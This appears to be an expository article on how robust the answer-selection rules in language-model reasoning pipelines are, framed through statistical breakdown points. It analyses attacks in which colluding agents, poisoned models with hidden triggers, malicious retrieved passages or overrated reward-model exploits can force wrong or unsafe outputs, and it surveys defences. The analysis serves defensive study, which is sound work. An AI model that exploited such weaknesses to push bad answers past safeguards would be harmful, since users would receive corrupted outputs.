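# Breakdown points of voting and selection rules in language-model reasoning

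## How reasoning pipelines choose an answer, and what a breakdown point measures

A large language model usually generates text by sampling each next piece from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question. Reasoning pipelines make use of this variation by collecting several candidates, each a complete answer with the reasoning that leads to it, and applying a selection rule, a procedure that reduces the candidates to one output. This is a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation to answer a question rather than to train the model.

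A selection rule can fail because several candidates share the same mistake, or because somebody has tampered with the candidates or with the scores used to choose between them. Statisticians measure a procedure's tolerance for bad data by its breakdown point, which is roughly the smallest share of the data that has to go bad before the procedure returns something useless. Extending this measure from averages of numbers to choices among answers takes care, because the classical definition does not apply to a finite list of answers.

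### One question, three selection rules

In a grade-school math problem, a baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each, sells 50 and then bakes 20 more. How many rolls are there now? The right answer is 84 − 50 + 20 = 54. A pipeline samples five responses from a model, with enough randomness that their chains of reasoning differ. Three end in 54. One stops before the last step and gives 34, and one subtracts the 20 instead of adding it and gives 14. A short program extracts the final number from each response and passes on the list 54, 54, 34, 54, 14.

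Majority vote returns the most frequent entry, here 54. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang et al., 2022) introduced the method as self-consistency. It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Only the final answers count, so two candidates that reach 54 by different steps are two votes for 54. Voting beat the usual practice of following the single most likely chain on all four language models in the study. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, solved 56.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with one chain and 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains.

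Majority voting needs only a plurality. The formula in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) counts identical extracted answers and picks the most common one, so the winner may have far less than half the votes. A correct answer that the model reaches only 30% of the time can still win if the wrong answers are all different, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out. More samples do not always improve accuracy, although the same guide describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of samples. If the model gives the wrong answer 34 with probability 0.4 and 54 with probability 0.3, further sampling makes 34 more likely to win.

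In best-of-N, the pipeline generates N candidates, a reward model (a separately trained model) gives each complete answer a score meant to track its quality, and the pipeline returns the candidate with the highest score. Suppose the five candidates above score, in order, 0.91, 0.86, 0.40, 0.88 and 0.15. The pipeline returns the first candidate, including its reasoning. Because best-of-N doesn't need matching answers, it also works for essays or proofs, where voting fails because no two candidates match. It ignores agreement between candidates, which is the only information a vote uses. If the reward model had given 0.95 to the candidate that ends in 34, the pipeline would have returned 34 even though three candidates agree on 54.

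Tree search uses the scorer earlier, with a process reward model that scores partial reasoning one step at a time. For the baker's problem, the language model might propose three first steps: 6 × 14 = 84, 6 × 14 = 74, and 6 + 14 = 20. The process reward model scores each step, and the search might keep the best two and drop the third. The language model then writes several continuations of each remaining branch, and the cycle repeats until the surviving branches reach final answers. The pipeline returns the finished branch with the highest score or puts the finished branches to a vote. Tree search wastes less computation than best-of-N on solutions that start badly, but it calls the scorer many more times, and a sound branch that receives one bad score early on is dropped before it reaches an answer.

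### What breaks an average

Suppose five models estimate a quantity as 50, 52, 54, 55 and 59. We then replace these estimates with 1,000,000, one at a time, starting with the smallest.

| Reports replaced | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54 | 54 | 59 |
| 50 | 200,044 | 55 | 1,000,000 |
| 50 and 52 | 400,034 | 59 | 1,000,000 |
| 50, 52 and 54 | 600,023 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

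One false report can move the mean or the maximum arbitrarily far. Two false reports move the median from 54 to 59, which is still within the range of the original reports, and a third can move it arbitrarily far. One false report can move the maximum that far only upward, since a tiny value can at worst lower it to the second-largest report. Best-of-N has the same asymmetry because it picks the answer with the highest score.

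Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his doctoral thesis of 1968, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave the version for finite samples in 1983. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, state the finite version as follows. Take a sample x of n numbers and an estimator T, and alter at most k of the numbers in any way at all. Then

breakdown point of T at x = (1/n) · min{ k : sup |T(x) − T(x′)| = ∞ },

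where the supremum runs over all samples x′ that differ from x in at most k places. In words, it is the smallest fraction of the data whose corruption can move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean this is 1/n. For the median it is (n + 1)/2, rounded down and divided by n, as Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, work out, so three fifths for a sample of five.

Some sources, such as the lecture slides *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023), define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of corrupted values that an estimator tolerates, instead of the smallest that breaks it. Under this definition, the median of five values has a breakdown point of two fifths and the mean has one of 0. Both conventions describe the same behavior, and the gap between them shrinks as n grows, but it is noticeable for small candidate sets, which are common.

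Hampel defined the breakdown point for distributions rather than lists, as how far the distribution behind the data can shift before the estimate escapes every bounded region of sensible values. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalls that he had been approximating the effect of small contaminations by straight lines, and needed some indication of how far from the clean distribution he could trust them. His rule of thumb is that the lines stay very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and remain usable somewhat beyond half of it. An estimate can therefore drift a good deal before it breaks down, and the breakdown point does not measure that drift.

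Huber's 1964 contamination model describes a source of bad data rather than a count of bad values. Each observation comes from the intended distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε. The data follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where ε is the contamination fraction. Hampel considers the model too narrow in theory but grants that it captures the most important departures from an ideal distribution.

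Under this model, the number of bad values in a sample is random. With ε = 0.2 and five independent draws, three or more are bad about 5.8% of the time, so a median of five can fail even though 0.2 is well below its breakdown point. With 25 draws, the chance that 13 or more are bad falls to about 0.04%. This improvement depends on independence, because if a single cause made every draw bad with probability 0.2, 25 draws would be no safer than five.

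### Answers that cannot be arbitrarily far away

The classical definition of a breakdown point requires a distance that can grow without limit, and the options of a multiple-choice question have no such distance between them. The baker's answers are numbers, but the distance between them doesn't measure how wrong an answer is, since 53 is as wrong as a million.

A related difficulty is that corrupted scores on a fixed scale can reverse a ranking even though the error in the average is bounded. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) applies Huber's model to panels of language models that act as judges and whose scores are averaged. It proves that at any positive contamination rate the average can be off by an unlimited amount, however many judges sit on the panel. But the true scores in its set-up lie between 0 and K, and the result requires reports outside that scale, which a pipeline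 can reject or clip. If every report is valid, corrupting a share ε of them shifts the average by at most εK, so the average does not break down in the classical sense. On a scale from 0 to 1, one bad judge in five can still shift the average by 0.2, which is enough to reverse the order of two candidates whose true averages differ by 0.1.

Davies and Gather argue that the problem is general. They trace the one-half limit on breakdown points to a symmetry, rather than to the usual explanation that nobody could tell good data from bad if more than half were corrupted. A reasonable estimate of location is translation-equivariant, which means that adding c to every observation raises the estimate by c. Oja (2005), in a reply also titled *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, shows in one line how the limit follows. With an even number of observations, shifting the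 first half up by c gives one altered sample, and shifting the second half down by c instead gives another. Every value in the first sample is c higher than the corresponding value in the second, so their estimates differ by exactly c. As c grows, at least one of the estimates must become unbounded, although only half the values in each sample are corrupted.

Without the symmetry, the breakdown point is no longer limited to one half, and it is easy to reach 1. Clipping any estimate to the range from −n to n is enough, because contamination then can't make it infinite. Xuming He (2005), in another reply, accepts the construction as legitimate mathematics but says it violates the spirit of the concept. The extreme case is a rule that ignores its data and always returns the same value.

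The replies propose several repairs. Tyler (2005), in his *Discussion*, replaces infinity with the largest possible distance between outcomes when there is one, as there is for directions. Xuming He suggests that a classifier breaks down when it does no better than a random guess. Genton and Lucas (2005), in their *Discussion* of the same paper, treat breakdown as a loss of information. Their main example is a time series in which each value equals θ times the previous value plus noise, with θ between −1 and 1. One enormous outlier drives the least-squares estimate of θ to zero, which is worthless as an estimate even though it lies in the middle of the permitted range. An answer of 34 to the baker's problem fails in much the same way.

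The definition of breakdown that carries over best to selection rules is in Davies and Gather (2005), *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*. It lets the analyst name a set of values "regarded as breakdown" and ask how much contamination brings the estimate to that set. Classical practice already did something similar for estimates of spread, counting zero as breakdown alongside infinity. Davies and Gather remained doubtful about extending the approach further. They write that whether such a definition is sensible has to be settled case by case, and that in every example they knew without a rich symmetry, either a breakdown point of 1 was attainable, the word "breakdown" fitted badly, or the definition itself was inadequate.

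*Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and groups"* (Davies and Gather, 2006) adds a variant for cases where no outcome is unacceptable in itself. In this variant, an estimate breaks down when the data become so symmetrical that it no longer has a definite value. A tied vote breaks down in the same way, because a rule that treats all answers alike has no basis for choosing among the tied answers.

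### A breakdown point for selection rules

Let x be the N inputs that an attacker or an accident can alter, let R be the selection rule, and let B be a set of outputs fixed in advance as bad. The breakdown point of the rule is the smallest fraction of the inputs whose alteration can force an output in B:

ε*(R, x, B) = (1/N) · min{ k : R(x′) ∈ B for some x′ that differs from x in at most k places }.

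Oja pictures this as a list of everything the procedure could return if s of its inputs were bad. The list can only grow with s, and the rule breaks at the smallest s for which the list contains a member of B. If there is no such s, the rule does not break on that input. If the output is in B before anyone alters an input, the breakdown point is 0.

This partly answers the objection about trivial rules. A rule that always prints 54, regardless of the candidates, is unbreakable on the baker's problem, but on almost any other problem its output is in B from the start. Comparing rules therefore requires a range of questions.

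A breakdown point also depends on the particular inputs, as Davies and Gather stress for the classical concept. One of their examples uses the median absolute deviation, which measures spread by the median distance from the median. If 11 values are all distinct, breaking this measure takes five replacements. In their example, five of the 11 values equal 1.3, so one replacement is enough. A sixth 1.3 makes more than half the values equal, and the measured spread drops to zero. Similarly, the number of corrupted candidates that a vote can withstand depends on the vote margin, which is the winner's votes minus the runner-up's.

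The definition assumes that corruption falls where it does the most damage, and random corruption can do much less. In the best-of-N example, an attacker who can raise one of the five scores to 1.0 picks the candidate that ends in 34, and the output is wrong every time. If the raised score belongs to a random candidate instead, that candidate is correct with probability 3/5, in which case the pipeline still returns 54, so the failure rate is 40%. The contamination fraction is one fifth in both cases. An experiment with random faults can therefore show a rule often returning the correct answer well past its breakdown point without contradicting the theory.

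The effect of bad data also depends on how they are spread. Some estimators of location find the densest clump in the data, within a window of a chosen width. A plurality vote does the same for answers but counts only exact matches, which corresponds to a very narrow window. Tyler simulated data in which 80% of the values spread broadly around 0 and 20% sat in a tight cluster around 5. With a narrow window, the estimate fell in the 20% cluster. Tyler also notes that bad data cannot break such an estimator if they are more widely scattered than the good data, even when they are in the majority. A vote can therefore tolerate a large number of unrelated errors, but a coordinated minority can still defeat it if the remaining votes are split.

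What counts as an input depends on where the corruption enters. It can affect the candidates, as when somebody replaces a chain of reasoning or one of several agents reports a false answer. It can also affect only the scores. In that case best-of-N still returns one of the original candidates, so if all five are correct, tampering with the scores cannot produce a wrong answer. If one candidate is wrong, inflating its score is normally enough to select it, unless a correct candidate already has the maximum score. Scores can also be corrupted without an attacker. In the panels that Acharya and colleagues studied, the software recorded zeros whenever it could not parse a judge's output. This happened on 33% of the multilingual prompts for the smallest judge on one benchmark, though the average over 13 judges was 3.4% on that benchmark and 0.6% on another.

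Corruption of the shared context is harder to express as a fraction. Suppose a misprint in the question turns the 6 trays into 8. Every careful chain of reasoning now arrives at 112 − 50 + 20 = 82, and the vote for 82 is unanimous. One alteration has spoiled all five candidates, and a rule that only compares candidates with one another cannot detect the error. A retrieved document containing a false statement or a gap in the training data can have the same effect. A common cause is anything that several candidates share and that can make them wrong together, and a breakdown point computed over candidates gives no protection against it.

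The breakdown point also depends on whether B is the set of wrong outputs or the set of unsafe ones. Suppose seven candidates give the dose of a drug. Four say 10 mg, which is correct, and three say 12 mg, which is wrong but harmless. If B is the set of wrong answers, the breakdown point is 1/7, because changing one vote from 10 to 12 produces a wrong output. If B is the set of dangerous doses, and 100 mg is dangerous, the breakdown point is 3/7. An attacker has to change two of the 10s and one of the 12s to 100, which then wins with three votes against two for each of the other doses. The dangerous answers in this example are all wrong, but an unsafe answer can also be correct, such as an accurate recipe for a poison.

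## Worst-case counts for voting rules

A majority vote fails when a wrong answer gets more votes than the correct one, so we can find its breakdown point by counting votes. Suppose a candidates give the correct answer and b give the most popular wrong answer. Each time an attacker replaces a correct candidate with a vote for that wrong answer, the correct answer loses one vote and the wrong answer gains one, so the margin shrinks by two. After r replacements, the wrong answer leads if b + r > a − r, or r > (a − b)/2. An attacker who can only add candidates shrinks the margin by one with each addition and needs more than a − b of them.

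If 22 of 40 candidates are correct, 8 share one wrong answer and the other 10 each give a different answer, the correct answer leads by 14 votes. An attacker who replaces 8 correct candidates (20% of the 40) with copies of the shared wrong answer wins by 16 votes to 14. Replacing 7 produces a tie at 15, which is enough if the tie-breaking rule favors the attacker. An attacker who can only add candidates needs 15 (27% of the resulting 55) to win by 23 votes to 22. If all 40 candidates had been correct, the attacker would have needed 21 replacements.

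The eight honest mistakes help the attacker because they are already votes for the answer that the attacker promotes. The attacker needs more changes to promote a dangerous answer that none of the 40 candidates gave. In that case the attacker has to change 12 correct candidates, which leaves 10 correct votes against 12. The breakdown point is therefore 30% for the dangerous answer and 20% for the wrong answer that already had eight votes.

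If the replacements fall on random candidates instead, it takes 11 of them on average to overturn the vote.

### Limits for a corrupted source

Nobody knows the vote margin before sampling, so a limit that a designer can use in advance has to come from probabilities. Suppose, as in Huber's model, that each candidate is corrupted with probability ε and honest otherwise. Let an honest candidate give the correct answer with probability p and the attacker's target, some particular wrong answer, with probability q. Every corrupted candidate gives the target. The correct answer then has an expected share of (1 − ε)p and the target has (1 − ε)q + ε. The correct answer stays ahead as long as (1 − ε)(p − q) > ε, which rearranges to

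ε < (p − q)/(1 + p − q).

This equals one half only when p = 1 and q = 0, meaning that honest candidates never err. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, it is 0.5/1.5, or one third.

| Honest candidates giving the correct answer (p) | Honest candidates giving the target (q) | Limit on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 5% | 46% |
| 60% | 10% | 33% |
| 55% | 20% | 26% |
| 40% | 30% | 9% |
| 30% | 5% | 20% |

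The last two rows show that accuracy alone doesn't determine the limit. A model that is right 30% of the time and spreads its errors over many answers tolerates twice as much corruption as one that is right 40% of the time but often gives the same wrong answer. An attacker who knows that wrong answer will choose it as the target.

Lago, Castellana and Nemše (2026), in *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*, reach the same limit for panels of language models that vote yes or no on a proposed answer. If a share α of the voters is corrupt, the share of honest voters who agree must exceed one half by more than α/(2(1 − α)). With a fifth of the voters corrupt, more than 62.5% of the honest ones have to agree. If the attacker can choose to replace only voters from the honest side, the limit in the notation above falls to (p − q)/2, which is one quarter instead of one third when p = 0.6 and q = 0.1.

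### Sampling error and corruption

Even when ε is below the limit, a vote can fail by chance. With p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the correct answer has an expected share of 48% and the target 28%. The target still wins about 7% of votes over 40 independent candidates and about one in a million votes over 400. When ε rises to 0.4, above the limit, the expected shares become 36% and 46%, and the correct answer can win only by chance. It wins about 24% of votes over 40 candidates and about 1% of votes over 400.

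Taking more samples makes a vote more reliable below the breakdown point and less reliable above it. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) includes a test in which three of five agents were told to give the same wrong answer, and accuracy fell when the number of votes rose from 1 to 40.

The same distinction determines what a statistical certificate for a vote is worth. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, give a rule for when to stop sampling. After each new candidate, their Martingale Majority Certificate compares the leading answer with the runner-up, and also with all the remaining answers combined. Sampling stops once both leads are too large to be luck, at an error rate fixed in advance, and the guarantee holds no matter how often one looks at the running count. The expected number of candidates is roughly

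2(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² · ln(1/δ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two leading answers and δ is the tolerated chance of error. For δ = 5%, the honest source above needs about 17 candidates. With a fifth of the candidates corrupt, it needs about 114. With two fifths corrupt, the procedure takes about 490 candidates and then certifies the attacker's answer. Nothing has gone wrong with the statistics at that point. The certificate establishes which answer the source gives most often, and Cordero-Encinar and Duncan don't present it as evidence that the answer is true.

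Lago and colleagues found a similar gap between stability and correctness in a small trial where 40 runs of language models each voted on 50 hand-picked cases. In 47 of the cases, a random panel of seven votes agreed with the full set of 40 at least 99% of the time. After they flipped the four most damaging votes in each case, this still held for 44. The vote was lopsided in most cases, so a few bad votes made little difference. But they had written 13 of the cases without enough information to settle the answer, and nine of those also passed a test of whether a panel would reproduce the wider population's decision.

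### Requiring agreement before release

Suppose a pipeline releases an answer only if at least k of n votes match, where k is more than half of n, and otherwise abstains. If all honest voters give the correct answer, k colluders can force the release of a wrong answer, and n − k + 1 can block the correct one by voting for anything else. The numbers for nine voters are as follows.

| Matching votes required | Colluders who can force a bad release | Colluders who can block a good release |
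|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so a stricter threshold gives more protection against bad releases but makes it easier to force the system to abstain. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the set B of bad outputs includes abstention. B may exclude abstention for a system that gives drug doses and can refer difficult cases to a pharmacist, but it probably includes abstention for a system that has to stop a machine in time.

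Honest mistakes reduce the number of colluders needed either to force a bad release or to block a release. With a threshold of seven out of nine votes, two honest votes for the attacker's target cut the number needed to force a bad release from seven to five. One honest mistake of any kind cuts the number needed to block from three to two. A high threshold is also unusable with mediocre voters, even without an attacker. If nine independent voters are each right 90% of the time, seven or more agree on the correct answer in about 95% of cases, but this falls to about 23% if each is right 60% of the time.

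Long texts almost never match, so *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares probabilities instead. Its procedure picks one of n models at random, generates a text from it, and computes the probability of that text under every model. It accepts the text with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all n, where s is the number of models assumed to be safe. If R attempts fail, it abstains.

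Suppose n = 5 and s = 3. A poisoned model gives some harmful text a probability of 0.5, and a clean model gives it 0.001. With two poisoned models, the three lowest probabilities average 0.001 and all five average about 0.2, so the procedure accepts the text about 0.5% of the time when it comes up. With three poisoned models, the acceptance rate is 56%. An attacker must therefore plant the same hidden trigger in more than n − s models for it to work. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The bound holds for any definition of "unsafe", even one that nobody has written down. It is one of the few results on selection rules that directly concern harmful outputs.

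This protection again comes with a risk of abstention. If s colluding models put all their probability on texts that no other model would write, the s lowest values are zero for every text and the procedure never releases anything. Defeating the protection takes n − s + 1 colluders and blocking every output takes s, so the two thresholds add up to n + 1, as they did for votes. Kalai and colleagues note that in the extreme case, s = 1, a single adversary can force abstention. They also warn that harmless language models may overlap very little, so the procedure can abstain often even without an attack.

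*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. After R failed attempts, when the original procedure would abstain, this version falls back to returning one of the rejected texts, chosen by a second formula meant to limit the influence of colluding models. The guarantee requires that fewer than half the models are unsafe, and its bound includes the probability that the fallback runs, (1 − Z)^R, where Z measures the overlap between models. With an overlap of 0.05 and ten attempts, the fallback runs 60% of the time, and the theorem puts no useful limit on how often its choice is unsafe.

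### Weighted votes

A weighted vote adds up the candidates' weights instead of counting each candidate once. The weight might be a reward model's score, the probability the model assigned to its own text, or the confidence stated in the candidate. If correct candidates tend to get higher weights, weighting widens the correct answer's margin and can let a correct minority win, but a corrupted minority can also win if its weights are high enough.

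Suppose an honest candidate may have a weight as low as 1 and a corrupted one as high as W. In the worst case the correct answer stays ahead only if (1 − ε)(p − q) > εW, so the limit becomes

ε < (p − q)/(W + p − q).

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the limit falls from one third at W = 1 to one seventh at W = 3 and about 5% at W = 10. Even if honest voters never err, the limit is 1/(W + 1), or one quarter at W = 3. If weights have no upper bound, one voter is enough to change the outcome.

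Even when weights are limited to a scale from 0 to 1, one candidate can outvote many honest ones if their weights are near 0. Nine candidates that each report a confidence of 0.1 have a combined weight of 0.9, so a single candidate that reports 1.0 outvotes them. Self-reported confidence is the worst case because the attacker writes both the answer and its weight. The vulnerability depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. A designer can cap that ratio by clipping the weights at both ends, but this discards some of the information they carry.

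*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) combines weights with abstention. The system releases the winning answer only if its share of the total weight exceeds a threshold, which is calibrated on questions with known answers to control the probability that the system answers and is wrong. On GSM8K it answered more than 95% of the questions and was right on 90.1% of those, while plain majority voting was right on 82% of all questions. Abstention alone would have raised accuracy only to about 86%, even if the majority had been wrong on every discarded question, so the weights must have changed some of the winners.

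They also prove that abstention improves accuracy exactly when correct winners clear the threshold more often than wrong winners do. An attacker who makes wrong winners look popular can cause them to clear it more often than correct ones. The calibration guarantee holds only on average over questions like those in the calibration set, so it doesn't cover attacks that begin after calibration.

### The majority barrier

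Changing how the same labels are counted cannot overcome a corrupt majority without some tradeoff. Proposition 1 of *The Consensus Trap* makes this precise for any rule, including randomized ones, that uses only the final answers, treats all voters alike, and treats all answers alike, so that renaming the answers renames the output in the same way. The proposition assumes that every honest voter gives the correct answer and every corrupted voter gives the same wrong one.

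The proposition states that no such rule can do both of the following:

- return the correct answer more than half the time whenever the corrupted voters are a minority;
- return the correct answer at least half the time when the corrupted voters are the smallest majority above half, such as three of five.

The proof relabels the answers. Suppose three of five voters answer the baker's problem with 54, which is correct, and two answer 34. A rule that meets the first requirement returns 54 more than half the time. If the labels are swapped, three voters say 34 and two say 54. Since the rule treats answers alike, it must now return 34 more than half the time. But three corrupt voters out of five could produce these same votes, so the rule fails the second requirement. Davies and Gather traced the one-half limit for averages to a symmetry under shifting the data, and the corresponding symmetry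 here is under renaming the answers.

Abstaining counts as a failure, because a rule that abstains hasn't returned the correct answer. A rule that always returns the less popular of two answers is correct when three in five votes are corrupt, but wrong when two in five are. Most designers would rather have protection against a corrupt minority.

Avoiding this limit requires dropping one of the three conditions. A pipeline can trust one voter more than the others, rule out some answers with an outside check such as running the arithmetic, or look at the reasoning, as *The Consensus Trap* does by having agents take turns writing a shared solution. Other ways of combining the same votes can be weaker than a single count. For example, if groups vote first and the group winners vote again, an attacker needs only a bare majority of the voters in a bare majority of the groups.

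### Certificates for retrieved passages

The margin count becomes a guarantee when something limits how many votes an attacker can control. This is plausible in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search engine finds passages relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. An attacker may get one malicious web page into the top ten results, but rarely six. Normally, all ten passages go into a single prompt, so one malicious passage can corrupt every candidate sampled from it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately, so that one malicious passage can corrupt only one of the ten votes.

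For multiple-choice questions, the certificate is the addition count from the start of this section. An attacker who inserts m passages pushes the m lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten and leaves the others unchanged. If the winner leads the runner-up by more than m votes among the remaining 10 − m passages, the attacker cannot change the result. An attacker who can rewrite m passages of their choice is stronger, so the replacement count applies, and the winner needs a lead of more than 2m votes among the original ten.

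Xiang and colleagues tested this on 100 multiple-choice questions with two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They certified correct answers against one malicious passage in ten for 71% of the questions with Mistral-7B and 69% with Llama-2-7B. Without an attack, the models answered 81% and 78% correctly. The gap of about ten points comes from questions that the models answered correctly, but by too small a margin to certify.

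Short written answers did much worse, with 26% to 38% certified. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" don't match as strings, so the system has to combine responses in some other way. One version counts how many responses contain each keyword, then has the model write a final answer from the keywords that pass a threshold. Certification requires checking every set of keywords that the attacker could push over the threshold, and it fails if any of them leads to a bad answer. In a test of larger attacks on short answers, certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious.

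These percentages are lower bounds that hold against any attack. When Xiang and colleagues ran two attacks against RobustRAG, it gave the attacker's answer at most 15% of the time. Computing the certificate requires clean passages and the correct answer, so it can be used to evaluate a system beforehand but not to detect an attack in progress.

Two methods from 2026 also rely on an honest majority but guarantee something different. In *PRA-RAG*, one of them, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object to RobustRAG's many calls to the language model, though Xiang and colleagues had measured a slowdown of only 1.2 to 3.7 times because each call is short. PRA-RAG forms subsets of the retrieved passages, turns each into a vector, finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of the vectors, and passes on the subset at its center. Most subsets must therefore be free of malicious passages. If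 ten passages are grouped into all 45 possible pairs, two malicious passages leave a majority of 28 clean pairs, but three leave only 21. Voting passage by passage could in principle tolerate four. On a standard set of search questions with a fifth of the passages poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%. The theorem bounds how far the chosen vector can move, but this doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same.

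In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) filter the passages before the model sees them. A separate model turns each passage into a vector that represents how the passage shifts the reading of the question, and the filter discards passages far from the majority. They prove that the filter keeps a majority-sized set of unpoisoned passages if fewer than half are poisoned and every poisoned passage lies some minimum distance from every clean one. They note that not every false passage will meet the second condition. Nobody can check that condition for a new question without knowing which passages are false. The RobustRAG certificate, by contrast, needs no assumption about what a malicious passage looks like.

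### Valid answers that split the vote

The limits above all assume that honest votes for a correct answer go to the same answer. When there are many possible answers, votes spread out and agreement is less informative. On 1,500 clinical cases with more than 100 possible diagnoses, *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) found that a vote among 20 models beat the best single model by only 1.8 percentage points.

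The problem is worse when several answers are correct. A researcher estimating a drug's effect from hospital records must choose which other variables to control for. Controlling for age alone, income alone or both may remove the same bias. All three answers are then valid, but a vote counts them separately. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak et al., 2026) gives an example in which a model is right 60% of the time but divides its correct responses evenly among four valid answers, so each gets 15% of the votes. A single wrong answer with the other 40% wins easily, even without manipulation.

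If valid answers have a total probability ρ, divided evenly among M of them, and one wrong answer has the rest, the wrong answer leads whenever M > ρ/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.6, two valid answers are enough for this to happen. The validity-fragmentation theorem of Vaidya and colleagues bounds the chance that a vote over K samples returns any valid answer. If the wrong answer is more probable than each valid answer by at least d, that chance is at most the number of valid answers times exp(−Kd²/2). In the example, d = 0.25, and the bound is below 1% at 200 samples. The breakdown point in such a case is zero because the expected winner is already wrong.

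Splitting also lets an attacker overturn an otherwise safe vote with fewer candidates. Suppose honest candidates are right 90% of the time and give the attacker's target 2% of the time. With one valid answer, the limit on ε is 47%. With six equally popular valid answers, each appears in 15% of honest candidates and the limit drops to about 12%.

Vaidya and colleagues found this pattern often in questions about causal diagrams. They looked at 576 sets of eight candidates, where every set contained at least one valid answer. An invalid answer was the sole winner of the vote in 226 of those sets (39%). Their remedy is a program that tests each candidate against the formal rules for a valid answer and ignores the vote count. It picked a valid answer in 68.6% of those 226 sets. In this experiment the program had the correct causal diagram and applied the same test as the grader, an advantage that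 few reasoning tasks offer.

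## Theory of selection by a reward model

Best-of-N has a breakdown point of 1/N. If a bad candidate has the top score, best-of-N returns it even when the other N − 1 candidates are correct. An attacker has to replace 33 of 64 correct candidates to win a majority vote, but only one to win best-of-64.

The figure 1/N doesn't account for how likely a top-scoring bad candidate is to appear. An attacker who controls one of 64 agents that each supply an answer will supply such a candidate on purpose, so the omission hardly matters in that case. It matters a great deal when all the candidates come from one uncompromised model and the reward model merely makes mistakes. If a share δ of the model's outputs are wrong answers that the reward model scores above every correct one, the chance that N independent candidates include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − δ)^N.

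| Overrated share δ | N = 10 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.5% |

The breakdown point of best-of-64 is 1/64 in every row, but the failure rate ranges from 0.6% to 47%. Keeping the failure rate below 5% requires δ below 0.08% at N = 64 and below 0.02% at N = 256. Errors this rare would barely affect a vote over many candidates.

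Best-of-N can return only what the base model produces. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, its ability to find a rare exploit therefore depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. It can make any kind of output at most N times as frequent as it is in the base model. Several of the remedies below replace this factor of N with a smaller, fixed number.

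### Quality at the top of the ranking

Reward models rarely place a whole class of wrong answers above every correct one, so a more general formula is useful. For a single prompt, rank everything the model might write by its score, and let u be an output's position in the ranking, from 0 to 1. An output at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of the others. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at position u. The expected true quality of the candidate that best-of-N returns is then

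V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

If there are no ties, a random candidate's position in the ranking is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of N positions is below u with probability u^N, so its density is the derivative, N u^(N−1). As N grows, this density concentrates near u = 1. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of the ranking 47% of the time, by the same calculation as in the table.

Suppose quality rises steadily with rank, Q(u) = u, but drops to zero in the top 1%. The integral is then V(N) = N/(N + 1) · 0.99^(N+1). A single random candidate has an expected quality of 0.49. Selection raises this to 0.81 at N = 10, but it falls to 0.51 at N = 64 and 0.08 at N = 256. This reward model would still do extremely well on a standard benchmark of pairwise comparisons, because it errs only on pairs that include an output from the top 1%, or about 2% of pairs.

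The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale does not change the outcome. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that V cannot have more turning points than Q. An extra candidate changes the output only if it outscores all the earlier candidates, so expected quality can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere.

### Tails of the scoring error

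Gui and colleagues then ask which kinds of scoring error make Q fall. In their basic model, a candidate's score is its true quality, which is bounded, plus an independent random error. A very high score can come from high quality or from a large error. Whether Q falls depends on which explanation becomes more plausible as scores rise.

Suppose half the candidates are right, with quality 1, and half are wrong, with quality 0. A right candidate scores s when its error is s − 1, and a wrong one when its error is s. The odds that a candidate with score s is right are therefore p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the density of the errors. Here are the resulting chances for three standard error distributions, each with scale 1.

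| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors (2 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% right | 73% right | 71% right |
| 6 | 99.6% right | 73% right | 63% right |
| 30 | almost 100% right | 73% right | 53% right |

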